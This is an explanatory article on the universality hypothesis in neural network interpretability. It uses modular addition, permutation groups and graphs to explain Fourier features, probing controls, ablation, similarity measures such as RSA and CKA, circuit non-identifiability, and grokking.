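# Do separately trained neural networks learn the same mathematical structure? The evidence from numbers, groups and graphs

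## What does it mean for separate training runs to learn the same mathematical structure?

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separate neural networks develop similar internal parts when they learn similar tasks. If it holds, researchers can apply an explanation of one network to others instead of having to explain each one separately. Much of the detailed evidence comes from mathematical tasks. Nobody can say beforehand what the right internal structure would be for photographs or prose, but mathematicians have known the possible structures for adding remainders or shuffling objects for over a century. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note in *A Toy Model of Universality* that they could therefore check what a network had learned against a known truth, whereas earlier methods could only compare one network with another.

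### Networks and training runs

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the output is called a neuron, and the output vector is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer.

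Network designs differ in how they connect their layers. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each layer feeds the next. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, also has attention steps, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Every step in a transformer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream.

Neural networks compute with vectors, so a network that handles symbols such as "17" first uses a lookup table to convert each symbol into a vector. This vector is called the symbol's embedding, and the network learns it during training. The network then outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A network that adds modulo 7 has seven logits, one for each possible remainder.

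A training run starts from random weights, and a procedure called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If two runs differ only in the seed, any difference between the finished networks comes from those choices.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images, defines two more terms. A feature is a direction in a layer, or a weighted combination of its neurons, that responds to a property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature can be a single neuron but doesn't have to be, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the essay fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

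### Numbers, groups and graphs

Every number has a magnitude and leaves a remainder when divided by another number. 19 and 20 are neighbours in magnitude, while 19 and 29 are further apart but leave the same remainder when divided by 10. A network that places numbers along a line captures their magnitude, and one that places them around a circle that repeats every ten numbers captures their remainder when divided by 10.

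A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity and inverses. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, which means adding and then taking the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. A larger group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and its operation is to do one shuffle after another. The order matters in $S_5$. For example, swapping the first two of five cards and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A network's task is to output the result of combining any two elements.

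A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, like stations and the track between them. Its structure is which nodes are neighbours and how many steps apart the others are. A neural network might be trained only on paths through the graph, without ever being shown the whole graph. We can then ask whether its internal representations arrange the nodes as a map of the graph would.

Groups need one further idea. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, swaps each group element for a matrix in such a way that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. (This use of "representation" has nothing to do with internal representations.) Take the numbers 0 to $n-1$ under addition modulo $n$, and let "add 1" become a rotation of the plane by the angle $2\pi k/n$, for some whole number $k$. Adding $a$ is then a rotation $a$ times as large:

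$$\rho_k(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi k a/n) & -\sin(2\pi k a/n) \\ \sin(2\pi k a/n) & \cos(2\pi k a/n) \end{pmatrix}$$

Successive rotations add their angles, so $\rho_k(a)\rho_k(b) = \rho_k(a+b)$. After $n$ steps the plane has made exactly $k$ full turns and is back where it started, as addition modulo $n$ requires. The number $k$ is the frequency. For $n = 7$, each step is about 51 degrees when $k = 1$. When $k = 2$, each step is about 103 degrees and the numbers go around the circle twice.

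Such a set of matrices is an irreducible representation, or irrep. It cannot be split into anything smaller because no line through the centre stays in place under all the rotations. Each frequency $k$ gives one irrep, but frequencies $k$ and $n-k$ trace the same circle in opposite directions and count as the same irrep. Addition modulo 7 therefore has three of these rotations, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. When every step is a full turn or a half turn, a single number (1 or −1) replaces the matrix.

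Researchers look inside networks for the sines and cosines in the matrix. A Fourier feature is a direction in an internal representation that varies as one of these functions. When $n$ is prime, every frequency from 1 to $n-1$ puts all $n$ numbers at different points on the circle, so any one frequency is in principle enough to do the addition, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one a network uses.

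There is also a choice for $S_5$, which has seven irreps, with matrices of 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows. One of the two one-row irreps sends every shuffle to 1. The other, the sign, shows only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which helps a network narrow down an answer but not determine it.

### Levels of agreement

Suppose two runs with different seeds both produce a network that adds modulo 7 correctly on all 49 pairs. We can infer very little from this about how the networks work internally, since one could have memorised the 49 answers while the other rotates points on a circle.

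At the opposite extreme, the two networks have the same neurons, possibly in a different order. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The test is therefore whether each neuron in the first network has a matching neuron anywhere in the same layer of the second.

A somewhat looser standard is agreement on a subspace up to rotation. Both networks may represent the same circle of seven points but orient it differently relative to their neurons, so that no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other, yet a single rotation maps the first circle onto the second. Whether the difference in orientation matters depends on the part of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so gives the neuron axes a meaning, whereas nothing in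 a transformer's residual stream singles out any axis. McCann's single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a clear case in nine runs of the small language model Pythia-70m. McCann took a tool that breaks one run's internal representations down into features and applied it to another run, where it did worse than guessing the average. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch of data, the tool did almost as well as on the run it came from.

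*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines these two levels exactly. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual axes match after reordering and rescaling. These terms describe geometry and are distinct from the weak and strong universality discussed below.

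Two runs can also learn the same set of features, even if those features are in different parts of the network. For example, both might use frequencies 1 and 3 but not 2. If one run uses only frequency 1 and the other only frequency 2, no rotation will make their circles match, because the number next to 0 is 1 on the first circle and 4 on the second. Deciding whether two features are the same is harder when there is no formula to check them against. Olah and colleagues warn that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would fire on many of the same images even though they are different features.

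The runs with frequencies 1 and 2 may nevertheless share an algorithm. Each turns its inputs into points on a circle, combines the rotations, and gives the highest logit to the answer whose angle matches the result. Two networks can also hold the same features but compute with them differently, so agreement at one level does not imply agreement at another. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found such a case in language models for computer code. Which concepts got their own circuits depended on the task, while the depth at which a model processed them and the way the circuits built up over the layers depended on the model. The study compared only two models, so it cannot show which difference between them was responsible.

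### From convergent learning to strong and weak universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, posed the question in roughly its modern form. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts and asked whether the networks had learned the same features. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues recorded how every neuron responded across a large set of images, then looked for the neuron in another network whose responses correlated most highly with it. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

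They then relaxed the requirement and tried to predict each neuron from a few neurons of the other network. On average, about five were enough in the first layer, and between two and three in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the axes that span them. In the later layers the predictions were poor however many neurons they allowed, so this conclusion rests mainly on the first two layers.

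Five years later Olah and colleagues turned the question into a hypothesis about mechanisms: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in four image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features if the claim were true in its strongest sense, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it were mostly false.

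Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, the models share only underlying principles, which each implements with features and circuits that are to some extent arbitrary. For addition modulo a prime, the weak form would mean that every run computes with rotations but arrives at its frequencies by chance, while the strong form would mean that the frequencies are also the same in every run. The researchers trained small networks to combine elements of several groups and found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

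Researchers have since extended the idea well beyond small networks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes universality as now including the proposal that artificial networks and brains all arrive at one shared structure, and the Platonic representation hypothesis makes a similar claim for large models of text and images. Even for modular addition, though, researchers disagree about what counts as the same structure. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes an earlier finding that two kinds of transformer add in two different ways. It compares the overall shape formed by all the neurons that share a frequency, and by that measure the two kinds look alike.

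### Three explanations of agreement

Two runs may agree because the task allows no alternative. Informally, the argument is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions must be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then under certain technical conditions, the share of neurons in the earlier layer that have an exact partner in the other network is at least $m/d$. Here $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinearity any network of that design must use to solve the task. In a layer of 100 neurons, a task that needs 80 guarantees partners for at least 80% of them, while a task that needs 8 guarantees partners for only 8%. A second theorem is that alignment at the last layer spreads back to the earlier ones. Both results are most informative for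 networks with few spare neurons, and many trained networks have plenty. Some tasks also allow more than one solution. Addition modulo a prime, for example, restricts networks to a family of frequencies but doesn't determine which ones they use.

Agreement may also come from the training data. Language models receive text through a tokenizer, which cuts it into units, and some tokenizers give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own unit. In many language models, the embeddings of numbers have strong periodic components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Models trained on similar text could learn the pattern from these frequencies, whether or not they can use it for arithmetic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes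 the more general point that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects their data, studying networks may amount to studying the structure of the data. For addition modulo 7, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the first, because the training data are entries in the group's addition table.

The remaining possibility is that the architecture and the optimizer favour some solutions over others that would work equally well. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one unit at a time, on the same text. Both developed the periodic components. A simple classifier could recover a number's remainder on division by 10 from the transformer's embeddings, but it did no better than chance with the LSTM's until the researchers added shortcut connections like those in transformers. The choice of optimizer also affected the result. Most large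 language models are transformers trained on overlapping text, so they should agree under all three explanations. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change the task, the data or the design while holding the other two fixed.

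## How do researchers show that a structure is present and shared?

To show that two networks share a structure, such as a circle of numbers, researchers have to find it in each network, check that each network computes with it, and show that the two versions match. Each step has its own methods, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Fourier transforms and principal components

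A network's embeddings form a table with one row per symbol. Let $x_n$ be the row for the number $n$, where $n$ runs from 0 to $N-1$. If the network places numbers around a circle that repeats every ten numbers, some columns of the table rise and fall with a period of ten. The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly they do so. For each frequency $k$, Fu and colleagues compute

$$F_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \exp(-2\pi i k n/N)$$

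The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the sum compares every column with both waves. The power at frequency $k$ is the squared length of the vector $F_k$. A pattern with period $T$ gives a peak at $k = N/T$, so with $N = 1000$ numbers, a period of 10 gives a peak at $k = 100$ and a period of 2 gives one at $k = 500$.

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the power unchanged, so researchers can compare the peaks of two networks even if their circles are tilted differently. But the power describes the embedding table as a whole, and Fu and colleagues prove that a peak does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding.

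Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A circle takes up two of these directions, and plotting the embeddings along them shows the circle. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA first and then takes the Fourier transform of the components. PCA ranks directions by variance, which may have little to do with their importance to the network, so a small circle can rank too low to be plotted. If two circles are the same size, PCA may also mix their directions, and the plot then looks tangled although both circles are clean.

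### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to read a property from an internal representation. A linear probe for the last digit of a number $n$ has one set of weights for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest weighted sum. A circular probe predicts $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/10)$, which together give a point on a circle, and rounds the point's angle to the nearest tenth of a turn.

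Sinusoidal probes recover the number itself. The version by Štefánik and colleagues gives each candidate value $r$ from 0 to 999 the score

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r)\,(Wx)_j$$

where $x$ is the internal representation and $W$ is a matrix that the probe learns. Each entry of $Wx$ has its own wave, whose amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ the probe also learns. An ordinary classifier with 1,000 separate sets of weights could never learn to recognise a number missing from its training data. A sinusoidal probe can, because the same waves cover every number. Štefánik and colleagues therefore test it on numbers that they held out of training, and it recovers most of them correctly in nearly all the layers they examined.

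Held-out numbers are just as important for linear probes. If an embedding has more than 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of 1,000 random vectors, so its accuracy on the training numbers is no evidence of structure. Fu and colleagues use tenfold cross-validation. They fit the probe on nine tenths of the numbers, test it on the rest, and repeat this until every number has been tested.

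Accuracy also has to be set against chance. A probe that is right half the time has learned nothing about odd and even numbers but a good deal about last digits. Cohen's kappa puts both on one scale:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 50% gives a kappa of 0 with two equally common classes and 0.44 with ten. In one of Fu and colleagues' transformers, kappa was 0.96 (98% accuracy) for remainders after division by 2 and 0.85 (86.5% accuracy) for remainders after division by 10.

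A probe can miss a structure that is present if it is the wrong kind of probe or was trained on unsuitable examples. Štefánik and colleagues compared their sinusoidal probe with TunedLens, a general tool that translates internal representations into predictions of the next token. They tested both on long numbers, which the tokenizer splits into pieces. TunedLens could not recover pieces more than two positions back, and recovered nearer ones only about half the time. The sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99% accuracy. Probes fitted on templated sums did badly on ordinary sentences, while probes fitted on ordinary sentences worked on both.

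### Controls for probes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks need a similar check, and that an untrained network can provide it. Researchers reset the weights to random values, repeat the whole analysis, and do this $B$ times. If $T$ is the score of interest, such as probe accuracy, then

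$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of untrained networks with } T \text{ at least as high as the trained one})}{B + 1}$$

With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. In a second test, probes that identify parts of speech beat those on the untrained copies only in the middle layers. An untrained network still passes on information about which words it received, which a probe can use, so accuracy above chance is not necessarily a result of training.

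A second control is to shuffle the labels, assigning remainders to numbers at random. If the probe still does well on its test data, something in the test is leaking the answers. A third control is to run the analysis on other tokens. Štefánik and colleagues compared number embeddings across models and did the same for 1,000 random word pieces, to check that any agreement was specific to numbers.

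They also ranked the Fourier frequencies in each model by strength and found that all the models agreed perfectly on the top 63 for numbers. They chose 63 because it was the highest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score is a result of that choice. The models still agreed much more on numbers than on random word pieces at that cutoff, but beyond about 250 frequencies they agreed more on the random word pieces.

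### Ablation and patching

A probe can read information that the network never uses. In ablation, researchers test for use by deleting part of the computation and measuring how much worse the answers become. The test is stronger when they also keep only that part and delete the rest. Chughtai and colleagues did both with a network trained to combine shuffles of five objects. They had traced its answers to two irreps, the sign, whose matrices have one entry, and another with four-by-four matrices, which makes 17 entries in total. When they kept only the 17 corresponding directions in the network's last hidden layer, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 12%. When they kept only the remaining contribution to the logits, the loss rose to 4.80, close to the 4.79 that would result from guessing evenly among the 120 shuffles.

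Researchers also have to decide whether to replace the deleted part with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its values from another input. This choice changed the result in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was choosing the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on. The experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

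Activation patching takes its replacement values from a chosen input. Suppose a network is adding 3 and 4 modulo 7, which gives 0. A researcher replaces the part that encodes 3 with the values it has when the network receives a 5. If the answer changes to 2, which is 5 + 4, that part carries the first number to the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect as

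$$S = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the other input, $M$ is the activity of the patched part, and $Y$ is a score for the output, such as the difference between two logits. The effect depends on both inputs. When the researchers calculated the effect exactly for the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average.

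Another problem is that circuits made of large components may not be specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits from language models for several tasks. Ablating the large components that recurred within a task reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, but the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same components. If two training runs both depend on such a component, that is only weak evidence that they share a mechanism for a particular task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from one example to the next.

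### Comparing two networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether the same items are similar in two networks. A researcher measures the similarity between one network's representations of each pair of numbers, does the same for the other network, and correlates the two lists of similarities. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating either network's representations doesn't change the result.

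RSA can still miss a shared algorithm. In the earlier example, two networks place the numbers 0 to 6 on a circle, one at frequency 1 and the other at frequency 2. In each network, the cosine similarity of two numbers depends only on their offset, the number of steps between them in a count that returns to 0 after 6.

| Offset | Similarity at frequency 1 | Similarity at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
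| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 |

Each offset occurs in seven of the 21 pairs, so the rows count equally. Both columns contain the same three values, shifted by one row, and their correlation is exactly −0.5. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three values minus their average, they add up to zero, so $ab + bc + ca = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2 + c^2)$, and dividing by $a^2 + b^2 + c^2$ gives the correlation.

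The two networks are therefore dissimilar by RSA, but the frequency-2 network puts each number $a$ exactly where the frequency-1 network puts $2a$ modulo 7. Relabelling 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 as 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 turns one circle into the other. This relabelling preserves addition, because $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, so both networks can add by the same algorithm. The correlation is closer to zero with a larger modulus. For addition modulo 113, one of the tasks Chughtai and colleagues studied, two circles with different frequencies have a correlation of about −0.02.

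Allowing every relabelling would make the test too easy, since any two sets of seven evenly spaced points on a circle would then match. Only six relabellings of the numbers 0 to 6 preserve addition modulo 7, one for each multiplier from 1 to 6. Even these would be hard to justify in a language model, which has to handle prices and dates as well as remainders, because relabelling 2 as 4 would change the meaning of a price or date.

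Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the embedding tables more directly. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables from the two networks, with the same items in the same rows and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor overall rescaling affects it. For the two circles it is exactly 0, because waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. Persistent homology, by contrast, compares the loops and holes in two sets of points without using their labels, and would match the circles.

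High-variance directions dominate both RSA and CKA, so a small circle may hardly affect either score. Scores can also change with model size for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such methods measure what researchers want to know, since networks may learn similar features in different ways.

Alignment methods try to map one network's embeddings, $X$, onto the other's, $Y$. The best rotation is the matrix $R$ that minimizes $\lVert XR - Y \rVert$. A general linear map has much more freedom than a rotation because it doesn't have to preserve distances. If the embeddings have more than 1,000 dimensions, a linear map can usually carry any set of embeddings for 1,000 numbers exactly onto any other, so researchers have to test it on numbers they didn't use to fit it.

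The strictest test pairs the two networks' neurons one to one (a permutation), much as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers. Among thousands of neurons, some pairs will correlate by chance. To measure how high these chance correlations are, researchers can shuffle the items in one network and match the neurons again.

### Can one network have several explanations?

A comparison between two networks is hard to interpret if either has more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched for explanations of a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates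 such as AND and OR.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

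Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. The explanations of these networks did not meet that standard. The networks were tiny, but Yavuz found something similar in three language models with over a billion parameters. The models answered questions that required an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. In 28 cases, patching 12 neurons made a model prefer the intermediate answer, like Simba. Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12 and found that in 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change alone.

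*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces this ambiguity to two sources. First, several descriptions may fit the same measurements, which researchers can address by restricting the kinds of description they allow. Second, several parts of a network may each be enough to produce the behaviour, and more varied interventions can help separate them.

If researchers find the same explanation in two networks, they have shown that it fits both, but another explanation might fit equally well. If they find different circuits, the difference may come from how they searched rather than from the networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from the same models, changing only the sample of input examples. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They caution that some of this instability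 may be sampling noise, which more data could reduce. Even so, circuits from two training runs that overlap by 56% may differ no more than circuits extracted repeatedly from one run. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 80%, measured over at least 100 resamples.

Researchers' choices in the analysis add to the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. The paper also reports that different defensible analyses produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

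Groups are an easier case because each irrep has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, so researchers can measure exactly how much of an embedding table lies in each subspace. It is harder to determine how the network then combines the irreps' matrices. A compact proof, which uses a proposed mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy, tests explanations of this step more strictly than ablation does.

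### Counting independent runs

Researchers who claim that a structure recurs need to state how many networks they trained independently and what differed between them. A structure that arises in only 47% of runs in general would still appear in all of four runs about one time in twenty, so four matching runs leave a lot of doubt about how common it is. A structure would have to arise in 94% of runs in general to have the same chance of appearing in all of 50. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks per design for each of seven groups, and 50 for the shuffles of five objects.

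It also matters whether researchers used the seeds to retrain the network or only to refit the probe. Refitting a probe with a new seed shows whether the probe is stable, but not whether another network would learn the same structure. Fu and colleagues average their probe scores over 30 runs (three seeds with ten rounds of cross-validation each), so the average covers at most three independently trained networks.

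Štefánik and colleagues compared eight public language models from three families. Models from different families differ in their training data and design as well as their seeds, so agreement among them is evidence that a structure persists despite these differences. But when two of the models disagree, retraining either one with a new seed might have produced just as large a difference.

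## What does a network learn when it is trained on modular addition?

In January 2023, two papers used sines and cosines to explain how small networks can learn modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a trained transformer. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that make a simpler network add correctly without training.

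Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. It reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible sums. Its embeddings have 128 entries. Four attention heads, which work in parallel, carry information from the two numbers to the equals sign, and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons follows. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest.

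### The trigonometric algorithm

The network first places each number on a few circles, one for each frequency $k$ it uses. With $\omega = 2\pi k/n$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos \omega a, \sin \omega a)$. The network then finds the point for $a+b$ from the points for $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b$$

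Both formulas multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the vector it copies from one number by a strength that depends on both. Two of the four heads form such products, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly make the embeddings larger, so the ReLU neurons apparently form the products for the remaining frequencies.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$:

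$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on frequency $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. This step needs no further products of inputs, since

$$\cos \omega(a+b-c) = \cos \omega(a+b)\cos \omega c + \sin \omega(a+b)\sin \omega c$$

and $\cos \omega c$ and $\sin \omega c$ are fixed numbers for each answer, which the network can store in its output weights.

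Take 4 + 5 modulo 7, with frequency 1. The number 4 sits at 206 degrees, at the point (−0.90, −0.43), and 5 sits at 257 degrees, at (−0.22, −0.97). The formulas give

$$\cos: \; (-0.90)(-0.22) - (-0.43)(-0.97) \approx -0.22$$
$$\sin: \; (-0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.97$$

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 103 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. The table below gives the scores for all seven answers, with every frequency weighted equally.

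| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.500 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.500 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.500 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.623, a margin of 0.377. Adding frequency 2 raises the margin to 2 − 0.401 = 1.599. Doubling the weight on frequency 1 would have raised it only to 0.754, so most of the gain comes from the two cosines giving their highest wrong-answer scores to different answers. Any two of the three frequencies give the same margin.

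A single frequency works much less well modulo 113, where some wrong answer always scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With frequency 14, the answer 8 places from the right one scores 0.998 and the answer 16 places away scores 0.994. Frequency 35 gives the answer 8 places away −0.990 but the answer 16 places away 0.961, so a third frequency, such as 52, is needed to lower the latter's total. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network uses, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. Some of these sets work better than others, but a network doesn't need one particular set.

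### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding table and found appreciable power at only six of the 56 frequencies. Five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later parts of the network, and they called these the key frequencies.

The same frequencies appeared in the neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variance in activity. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The algorithm requires the neurons' activity along each direction to be a multiple of $\cos \omega(a+b)$ or $\sin \omega(a+b)$, and that single term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A sum of five cosines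 explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits.

The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network depends on these components. The intact network had a test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. In the neuron layer, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and deleting only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

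The ablations are strong evidence that the answers come from these five frequencies, but weaker evidence of how exactly each part of the network follows the formulas. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, rechecked the public copy of the network, which still solved all 12,769 pairs, and then studied the MLP layer's contribution at one frequency at a time. They fed in points from all around the circle, including those between the 113 numbers. The formulas combine two points by multiplying them as complex numbers, which turns a tiny circle of inputs into a tiny circle of outputs. In the network, the outputs formed ellipses, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide. At frequency 42, the map also reversed orientation at 21% of the points. Training used only the 113 numbers, so it did not require the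 network to follow the formulas between them.

Matching logits also do not show how a network forms the products in the middle step, and researchers have since disagreed about whether all transformers do this the same way.

### Grokking and progress measures

The network fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

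Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures to see whether the change inside the network was equally abrupt. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits. A low restricted loss means that the trigonometric algorithm already works, even if the full network still answers wrongly. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers should depend only slightly on any one frequency and so survive the removal, which means that a network with a high excluded loss no longer relies on memorisation.

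During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell together with training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so removes memorised answers once the network can answer correctly without them.

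Later work has found the same order of events. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 97 with 30 seeds, and 29 runs reached 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training pairs by step 250, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. On average, restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before. Timing also varied in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), where a 12,000-parameter model learned modular arithmetic written as text. Across ten seeds, the jump in test accuracy came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760.

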